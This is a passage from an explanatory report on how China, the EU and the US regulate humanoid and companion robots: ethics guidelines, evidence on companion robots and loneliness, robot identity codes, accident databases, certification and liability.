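The August draft guideline addresses such effects by calling for social-impact assessment. According to Xinhua, the assessment would apply to both the development and the use of humanoids, but the method is still undecided. It would need to cover the operator as well as the robot, because the same model can affect residents differently depending on how it is used. One companion robot in a nursing home may give residents something to talk about, but if the home buys twenty and dismisses its night staff, the robots could leave residents more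 isolated.

### The science ministry's guidelines

The science ministry's *Ethical Guidelines for Intelligent Robot Research and Development* are non-binding. An AI subcommittee of China's national science ethics committee wrote them. As 谷业凯 reports, they set out five principles and general requirements for all intelligent robots, not only humanoids. Stricter requirements apply to robots that serve vulnerable people or interact emotionally, and to robots that are highly autonomous or have changed significantly.

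For highly autonomous robots, developers are to define which decisions the robot may make alone and which a person must confirm. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told 刘垠 that software mistakes can sometimes be rolled back, but a robot's mistake may be a physical act that can't be undone. This suggests that a person should confirm actions with irreversible consequences. For example, a care robot could fetch a pill box by itself but wait for confirmation before handing over a changed dose. Requiring confirmation at every step would be counterproductive, because people who approve requests all day stop checking them.

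The guidelines require developers to let a person take control of a humanoid. The balancing software has to keep running while that person decides where the robot goes and what it does. The person also needs time to understand the situation. Li Tao says supervision has to be a real ability to understand, judge and intervene, and a stop button on a robot whose plans nobody can understand only lets a person intervene.

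A robot that learns is harder to supervise because its behaviour may change after the ethics review. The guidelines require developers to keep its behaviour within a range that people can supervise, and to repeat the risk assessment after a major update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting. They do not define how large a major update is, so makers that update their software every month may not know which updates require a new assessment.

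Some ethicists would allow robots more freedom. Yang Qingfeng, lead author of the Fudan report, told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that people should not see humanoids purely as tools. He favoured firm limits on their basic ethical settings but would allow some unsupervised learning beyond those settings. The two positions are compatible only if the firm limits hold while the robot learns, and developers cannot yet guarantee that for a neural network.

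### Overlap with China's rules on AI companions

China's July 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI already regulate services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Prada reports that China has barred companion apps from acting as virtual boyfriends or girlfriends to minors, and that ByteDance and Tencent removed some romantic features as a result. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft included a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave the conversation, and a human takeover if a user spoke explicitly of suicide.

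The service rules apply to whoever provides the conversation, and the ethics standard would apply to the robot as a product, so a humanoid that talks through a cloud service would fall under both. This overlap is useful because a laboratory tests a robot before sale, but the provider can replace the cloud model a week later, and only continuing duties on the service would cover that change. A product standard is still needed to address touch or require a physical switch, which the service rules cannot do. A humanoid that runs its model entirely on board, with no continuing service, might fall outside the service rules.

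Some duties designed for apps are hard to apply to robots. A robot without a screen cannot show a pop-up reminder, for example. The ban on virtual partners for minors is even harder to apply, because an app can link an account to one person's age, while a household robot may talk to both a father and his 12-year-old daughter. To treat them differently, the robot has to recognize who is speaking, probably from a face or voice, which would mean the maker collects the child's biometric data. A sensible default would be to turn off romantic behaviour whenever a minor might be in the room, which requires only a rough estimate of age.

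### British, IEEE and European rules

The international documents differ from the Chinese proposal mainly in that most of them guide the designer's process instead of requiring particular features.

| Document | What it covers | Force and date |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Identifying and reducing ethical hazards in robots | Voluntary guide; 2016, revised 2023 |
| IEEE 7000 | A process for building ethical values into a design | Voluntary; 2021 |
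| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for autonomous systems | Voluntary; 2021 |
| IEEE 7014 | Systems that imitate empathy | Voluntary; 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on harmful manipulation and exploitation | Binding since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 |

BS 8611, a British guide, extends the method of ISO 12100 from injuries to ethical harm, which includes harm to psychological and social well-being. The 2016 edition lists deception and addiction to robots among the hazards. A designer who followed the guide would probably consider every danger that China's five rules address, but could decide that a warning was enough where the Chinese standard requires a switch.

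IEEE, an international engineering association, publishes the **IEEE 7000 series**. Under IEEE 7000, designers ask the people a system affects what they value and trace those values to technical requirements. IEEE 7001 is more useful to a tester because it grades transparency in levels for different groups, including users and bystanders. China's drafters could borrow that approach for the notice rule. IEEE also has a recommended practice on social robots, meant to help developers build ethical behaviour into a design and avoid conflicts with existing regulation. At ISO, a proposed guide to designing human-like agents (ISO/NP 26503) would contain no specific requirements.

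The EU AI Act is the closest comparison because it binds makers that sell in Europe. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI by the time the interaction starts, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. That exception might cover a metal humanoid with a visor for a face, seen in daylight, but it might not cover one with silicone skin and probably would not cover a robot heard through its speaker from another room. China's rule has no reported exception and continues to apply after the first meeting, so it gives more protection to people who forget they are interacting with AI.

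Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A robot that used guilt to make an older man cancel an operation could fall under the ban. One that made him reluctant to go out might not, because a regulator would have to prove that this caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The Chinese rule as reported has no such threshold, so it would cover ordinary clingy behaviour, but makers would find it harder to tell what is prohibited.

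杨庆峰 and colleagues note that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to the availability of technical standards. The proposal did not change the dates for the ban on manipulation or the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

The best trials of companion robots involve Paro, a robotic baby seal. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care facility to sessions with Paro or to their usual activities. After 12 weeks of two sessions a week, loneliness had fallen in the Paro group compared with the control group. The trial was small, and some of the benefit may have come from the attention residents received during the sessions.

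Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger trial, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, with 415 people in 28 Australian care homes. One group had 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, another had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the third had usual care. In video recordings, Paro increased pleasure and reduced agitation more than usual care did. It did better than the switched-off seal only at keeping people engaged. This is close to a test of China's emotional switch, and it suggests that much of the comfort may remain when the simulated emotion is turned off. But the patients had dementia and the robot was a soft toy that could not talk, so the result may not hold for a humanoid that someone has confided in for a year.

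The evidence on conversation comes from chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use, but a week is too short to show whether users become dependent.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. The assigned conditions made less difference than how much people used the chatbot. Those who chose to use it more ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

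The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so their results do not establish that heavy use causes loneliness. People who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more often. Both explanations may be true for different users, and they imply opposite rules, because a limit would help people whom heavy use isolates but would take a comfort away from people who use the chatbot heavily because they are already isolated, without addressing their isolation.

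To separate the two, researchers would need to give companion humanoids to a random half of the people on a waiting list and follow both halves for a year or more. China could do something similar through the care robot pilot that MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs are running from 2025 to 2027, which includes emotional companionship. Makers of home robots must test each product in at least 200 households for at least six months. Even a trial of this size could miss rare harm. If 1% of users became seriously dependent, a trial in 200 households with one user each would have a 13% chance of finding no cases. The pilot would be far more informative if the ministries pooled the results and added households without a robot for comparison.

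### Whether the limits should be binding

One argument for binding limits is that a company charging a monthly fee earns more from a user who cannot bear to cancel. A maker that voluntarily designs its robot to encourage less attachment may therefore lose money to one that does not, and only a rule that applies to all makers removes that disadvantage. The people most at risk, such as young children and people with dementia, are the least able to protect themselves by choosing a better product. Experts and regulators were already asking in July for clear ethical boundaries on companion robots, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

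The harm can be extreme. 杨庆峰 and colleagues describe the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father has sued Google, alleging that the chatbot drew his son away from reality. A single disputed case cannot establish how common such harm is or what would have happened without the chatbot, but it is a reason a regulator might not want to wait for a two-year trial.

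One argument against a two-hour limit on companionship is that some users have no friends for a robot to replace. A housebound woman who sees a carer for half an hour a day spends her other waking hours alone, and the limit would add to that time without bringing her more human company. MIIT accepts, as Prada notes, that companion robots help with elderly care, and its pilot promotes them. Attachment may also be part of how they help, because it is hard to feel understood by something that means nothing to you. People depend on pets in much the same way, and few would support limiting the time they spend with a dog.

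Vague wording adds to this danger. A manufacturer that faces penalties for "excessive" companionship, but does not know what counts as excessive, may remove emotional features. Isolated people would then lose the benefit, even if the drafters meant to restrict only the worst products.

This objection is strong against a general limit on companionship for adults, because the evidence about what heavy use does is weak, but it has little force against the other four rules. The housebound woman loses no company if her robot admits to being a robot, asks before it embraces her, has a switch she never presses and lets her end a conversation without protest. Drafters could make those four rules binding now, with a precise list of forbidden tactics, and put the limit on companionship in a recommended standard until longer trials show who needs it. They have reason to go further for children, because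 a child who spends those hours with a robot may miss the practice with other children that friendship requires.

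## Certification, robot identity codes and accident records

Limits on contact force and bans on emotional pressure protect people only if someone checks that robots comply and can trace who was responsible when one does not. China has started with tracing, and by mid-2026 robot makers had registered identity codes for more than 28,000 humanoids. China has no compulsory safety certificate for humanoids, and its accident database is still only planned.

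### The identity code and the lifecycle platform

The identity initiative that MIIT/TC8 released with the February system gave no robot a code. By 10 June the committee had launched a platform in Beijing to do so. It covers a humanoid's life from development and sale to repair and recycling, according to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). A companion specification sets out a 29-character code:

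| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Product model |
| 13–29 | The individual robot |

A robot's identity code works like a car's identification number. The platform can link records such as repair history and test results to the code, but the code itself does not contain them.

*人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (周, 2026) reports that the specification also requires every humanoid sold or used in China to be registered. A repairer who replaces a key part must be authorized, and must link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. Before a robot is recycled, its data must be erased and its links cancelled. The retest could matter most for safety, because a new knee motor can change how a robot walks, but the report does not define a key part or describe the test.

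By June the platform covered more than 100 companies and 200 models. The figure of 28,000 robots is also from June. 杨 repeated it in August, so the total may have grown little over the summer, or nobody may have updated it. A pilot in Hubei province planned to start official numbering only after the national standards came out, according to humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*.

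Two later proposals would make codes compulsory. The ethics standard proposed in December would bind each humanoid to a unique code that nobody can alter. MIIT's draft rules on product identification codes, open for comment until 5 December, would go further and cover every kind of robot. 中财网 (2026), in *工信部发文，事关机器人*, describes the procedure:

1. The maker applies for codes through an official platform. It can normally claim up to three times its previous year's output, so a company that built 1,000 robots could claim 3,000 codes.
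2. Before a robot leaves the factory, the maker puts the code on it in at least three forms: one that people can read, one that machines can read and one in digital storage.
3. The maker files the code's details within 20 working days and answers for their accuracy.

A robot could therefore work for almost four weeks before it has a record. Requiring makers to file before delivery would prevent this.

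The draft rule relies on GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended standard that was still a draft in November. IT之家 (2026), in *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见*, points out that citing the standard in a ministry rule would make it binding in practice. The standard's code consists of a maker code, a product description, a sequence number and "other", which do not match the four parts of the humanoid code. The draft rule lets makers file their own serial numbers for robots already sold, but whether the 28,000 existing codes will stay valid is unconfirmed.

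Any printed label can be altered. Having three copies of the identity code helps, because a thief who changes the label also has to change the digital copy, but a fraudster could still copy all three onto another robot. A chip that proves its identity with a secret key would make such copying much harder. Stan reports that one of the nine proposed mandatory standards concerns cryptography, though its contents are unpublished.

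### What a code can show after an accident

If a humanoid knocks over a customer in a shopping centre, the customer can photograph its identity code, which shows the maker, the model and the individual robot. The maker can then look for the same fault in other robots from that batch, and a regulator can check whether a repairer replaced a leg joint without retesting it.

Customers may not be able to see the records linked to a robot's identity code, although anyone nearby can read the printed code itself. The published accounts describe makers, operators and regulators tracing robots, but do not mention access for injured people.

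The code also cannot show how fast the robot was walking, whether its cameras detected the customer or whether someone was steering it remotely. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs MIIT/TC8, told 周 that without trustworthy real-time data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defective product. Collecting such data requires a recorder like the ones in cars, which keep data from the last few seconds before a crash.

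Movement data would take up little storage space. Recording the position, speed and torque of each of the Unitree G1's 29 joints as four-byte numbers 200 times a second produces about 70 kilobytes a second, or 2 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift. Video takes more space and intrudes on bystanders' privacy, so a recorder could overwrite it continuously and save it only after a fall, a collision or an emergency stop.

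The recorder also needs its own small battery, because a fall may cut the robot's power. Its clock needs to match the cloud server's, because if the two differ by two seconds, investigators may be unable to tell whether a stop command arrived before or after the collision.

One of the nine proposed mandatory standards covers data recording, according to Stan. These requirements would naturally belong there, but MIIT has not published what robots would have to record, for how long, or who could read the data.

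EU law is more specific. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. These logs are meant for regulators checking compliance, so an injured worker might still need a court order to see them.

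### The planned accident database

Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang about the planned accident database but did not say who would have to report accidents, whether the public could see the reports or when the database would open.

Pooling accident reports would reveal faults that one company cannot see alone. Suppose a joint used by many makers causes one injury per 10 million hours of work. A company with 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would see one injury in five years and could dismiss it as bad luck. If all 28,000 registered robots had the joint and worked the same hours, there would be five or six injuries a year.

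An accident database needs injury rates as well as counts. If one model has 12 injuries among 10,000 robots and another has 3 among 1,000, the second has the higher rate, 3 per thousand compared with 1.2. The code register could supply the number of robots, but somebody would also have to collect their working hours, because a robot that is rarely used has few chances to hurt anyone.

Accident records should also include falls that injure nobody, because they are more common and often have the same causes as falls that do. US employers must report a work-related death to the federal safety agency, OSHA, within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Those rules would not cover a humanoid that collapsed in an empty aisle. Makers have little reason to report such incidents voluntarily if customers can hold them against their products, so China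 might get better data by keeping near-miss reports confidential and publishing only the totals.

### Certification and market access in China

Chinese makers can have humanoids tested or certified today, but this is mostly voluntary. China has had a voluntary certification mark for robots, CR, since 2016. Its general compulsory certification scheme, CCC, covers some types of electrical product but has no category for humanoids.

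MIIT's conditions for the industrial robot industry are also voluntary. *工业机器人行业规范条件（2024版）* (2024) describes them as guidance with no role in administrative approval. They mainly cover the company, so a place on MIIT's list is weak evidence about any particular robot. A robot maker needs average annual revenue of at least 50 million yuan over three years, a minimum level of research spending and no major safety accidents in that time.

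Public money gives makers a stronger reason to test their robots. Beijing offers up to 500,000 yuan for a new robot's first use in a real setting, and applicants must submit a report from an officially accredited laboratory. The report only has to cover the specifications in the city's product catalogue, so a maker can receive the money without testing the robot for every hazard.

The committee plans a market access system based on "built-in safety", which presumably means that makers design safety into the robot instead of relying on a fence or a manual. China could enforce this through compulsory certification, or it could let makers declare compliance and then inspect samples from shops. Certification would catch more of the dangerous designs before sale, but it requires accredited laboratories and agreed test methods, and China began drafting its national test methods for humanoids only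 in August. Regulators would also have to specify which software updates require a new test.

### Who has to prove safety, and when

| Place | Who carries the main duty | When | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| China today | Maker and seller, under general product law | At sale | None specific to humanoids |
| China under the proposed mandatory standards | Maker, seller and importer | Before sale | Undecided |
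| EU, Machinery Regulation | Maker | Before sale | Only for listed types of machine and safety component |
| EU, high-risk duties in the AI Act | Provider of the AI system; some duties for the business using it | Before sale and during use | Depends on the system |
| US | Employer | Throughout use | No general approval for robots |

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a maker assesses the risks, writes a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine, usually without an outside examiner. However, an independent "notified body" must examine safety functions that rely on machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. This requirement would clearly apply to a robot that keeps learning how to avoid people while it works. It is less clear whether it applies to robots whose networks stop learning before sale, which would include many humanoids.

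The AI Act's high-risk duties include risk management, data governance and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses is based on what the AI does. Software that assigns tasks to workers according to their behaviour is on the list, but carrying boxes in a factory does not put a robot on it. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) is therefore too broad in expecting humanoids in factories and hospitals to fall under the list. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment.

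Robot Today's date of August 2027 for AI in products comes from the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. They also agreed to deal with AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation, so it will probably matter more to humanoid makers than the AI Act.

US federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Electrical equipment used at work generally needs approval from a recognized laboratory, but OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, though an inspector can cite it as evidence that the industry recognized a hazard. An American factory can therefore buy a humanoid that nobody has certified as safe to work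 beside, and must decide for itself whether it is safe.

### Whether China certifies the robot and others the application

Robot Today argues that China certifies the robot's intelligence, giving it a grade that it keeps when its job changes, while North America certifies the application, meaning the robot, its task and its workplace together. If this were right, the burden of proof that falls on the integrator in America would fall on the maker in China.

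Part of the argument is correct. The October standards measure the robot's abilities, such as how fast it can walk and how often it can grasp an object. MIIT's November grading standard also rates the robot. Its levels run from L0 to L5, though Robot Today incorrectly lists them as Lv1 to Lv5. Neither the October standards nor the grading standard requires a tester to examine a particular workplace.

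The February system does not provide certification, and the standards for measuring ability are voluntary and do not establish that a robot is safe. China also has a standard for complete industrial robot installations, GB 11291.2, and the June proposals would add standards for humanoids in substations and appliance factories, as Tang reported in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

In both the US and the EU, the robot and its application need separate assessments. The American standard, R15.06, adopts ISO 10218-1, which sets requirements for the robot itself, and EU law requires the maker to assess its machine before sale. It is misleading to say that the US system "certifies" each new task, since neither OSHA nor R15.06 requires an official certificate for one.

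China's humanoid standards differ mainly in how far they have progressed. China has finished standards for humanoids' abilities, proposed mandatory ones for the product, and barely begun on those for the places where humanoids will work. If the mandatory product standards take effect first, a Chinese factory could buy a humanoid that meets them all and still have no humanoid standard for deciding whether it can safely carry boiling solvent past a worker.

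### A Chinese humanoid in a European factory

Suppose a company in Shenzhen sells a 70 kg walking humanoid to a car-parts factory in Germany in March 2027 to carry crates between two production lines. The EU and China have no agreement to recognize each other's safety assessments of machinery, but European assessors can still use many of the Chinese measurements.

| Chinese result | Use in Europe | What remains to be done |
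|---|---|---|
| Identity code | Helps trace the robot | Add the CE mark and the details of the maker and importer |
| Intelligence grade | No legal standing | Nothing replaces it |
| Tests under the October standards | Background evidence on ability | Assess the hazards when a grasp or a step fails |
| Electrical tests that follow IEC methods | Often reusable, if the laboratory and report are acceptable | Test any European differences, such as a new charger |
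| Reliability data for a safety controller | Reusable if the part and its use are the same | Calculate the performance level of the whole safety function |
| Stopping and fall tests | Useful for planning | Repeat them with the factory's crates and floor |
| Contact-force measurements | Useful for comparison | Measure again with the real tools and load |

The stopping tests will probably cause the most trouble, because the safety function depends on balancing software that has no established performance level. A notified body must examine that software if it counts as self-evolving machine learning. Otherwise, the maker can assess it without one, but will still lack evidence of its performance level.

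An integrator who connects the humanoid to production lines and a safety controller may become the legal manufacturer of the combined installation, and would then need to sign a separate declaration. The factory also has to assess the risks to its own workers. If it later uses the robot to carry sheet metal instead of crates, it needs to revise that assessment, because sharp edges change the injuries a collision can cause. A change large enough to count as a "substantial modification" could make the factory itself responsible as a manufacturer.

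Again, the electrical data would be useful in an American factory, but the grade would have no standing. The employer or its integrator would assess the task under R15.06. Robot Today also mentions TR R15.108, an American technical report with a method for analysing the hazards of legged robots. It could help with falls but is only guidance.

### Dividing responsibility

陈文昊 and colleagues advise companies to assign responsibility according to who could make the decision or stop the danger, whatever the contract calls them. The table applies that advice to a hypothetical accident in which the humanoid in the German factory walks into a worker crouching beside a shelf.

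| Party | A mistake that could have caused it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The robot takes longer to stop than the manual states | Stopping tests, movement log |
| Model supplier | An update makes the robot worse at recognizing crouching people | Model versions, test results, update times |
| Integrator | Someone removed a safety limit during installation | Settings before and after, risk assessment |
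| Operator | The factory extended the robot's route into a storage area | Permissions, site plans, training records |

More than one of these may be true, since a careful maker could have designed the robot to refuse a route outside the assessed area and the factory, if careful, would have asked before changing the route. The lawyers point out that the model supplier may know nothing about the robot's movements, while the maker may be unable to explain the model's update. They recommend deciding before delivery who keeps each record, in what format and for how long, and who may suspend the robot after an accident. They also warn against logging everything, because privacy and trade secrets need protection.

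Companies can agree by contract which of them finally pays, but they cannot use it to remove their duties to the injured person. Under China's Civil Code, someone hurt by a defective product can claim from either the maker or the seller. Whichever pays can then recover the money from the other if the other was at fault. A maker can escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence should not succeed easily for makers of learned controllers, because engineers already know that such controllers make mistakes on unfamiliar scenes, even if they cannot predict which ones.

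The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which includes the robot in this example. It treats software as a product, so the model supplier could be liable as well as the robot's maker. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective. Companies selling to the EU therefore have a financial reason to keep good logs well before China requires any.

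As reported, China's proposed ethics standard does not list integrators among the parties with duties, although they often choose the safety settings. The drafters could add integrators by name, or state that anyone who changes a safety limit takes on the maker's duties for that change.

### China's part in international standards

Yin told 杨 that the committee wants to take part in international standards, lead some of them and turn "Chinese solutions" into an international consensus. Xu Xiaolan of the Chinese Institute of Electronics said in the same newspaper that Chinese companies made 90% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Their engineers may therefore see more failures in everyday use than anyone else, and their data would be valuable for a safety standard if they shared it.

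On 17 July 2026, a forum at the World AI Conference launched the drafting of global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence, covering subjects including planning, human-machine interaction and functional safety (China Daily, *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins*, 2026). Such guidelines could spread Chinese ideas quickly, but they have no legal force and do not replace an ISO standard.

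In some areas China is writing national standards before international ones exist. According to the public notes to its October standard on decision-making, the drafters adopted no international standard because they found no comparable one abroad, as *Beijing Daily* reported in its interview with E Lei. China can offer its own text when ISO takes up the subject.

China cannot pass an ISO standard alone, however large its share of the market, because each member country has one vote. A new project normally needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, as well as experts from several countries. Chinese drafters would have to persuade engineers in other countries that a method works, which is harder if the evidence comes from one maker's robot.

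Exporters would benefit if they succeeded. European law gives special weight to standards that the EU has formally recognized, and many of those are European editions of ISO standards. So if ISO 25785-1 included a Chinese method for testing how a humanoid stops, a European assessor could accept a test the Shenzhen company had done in China without first deciding whether the method was sound. The method would help the company far less as a national standard.
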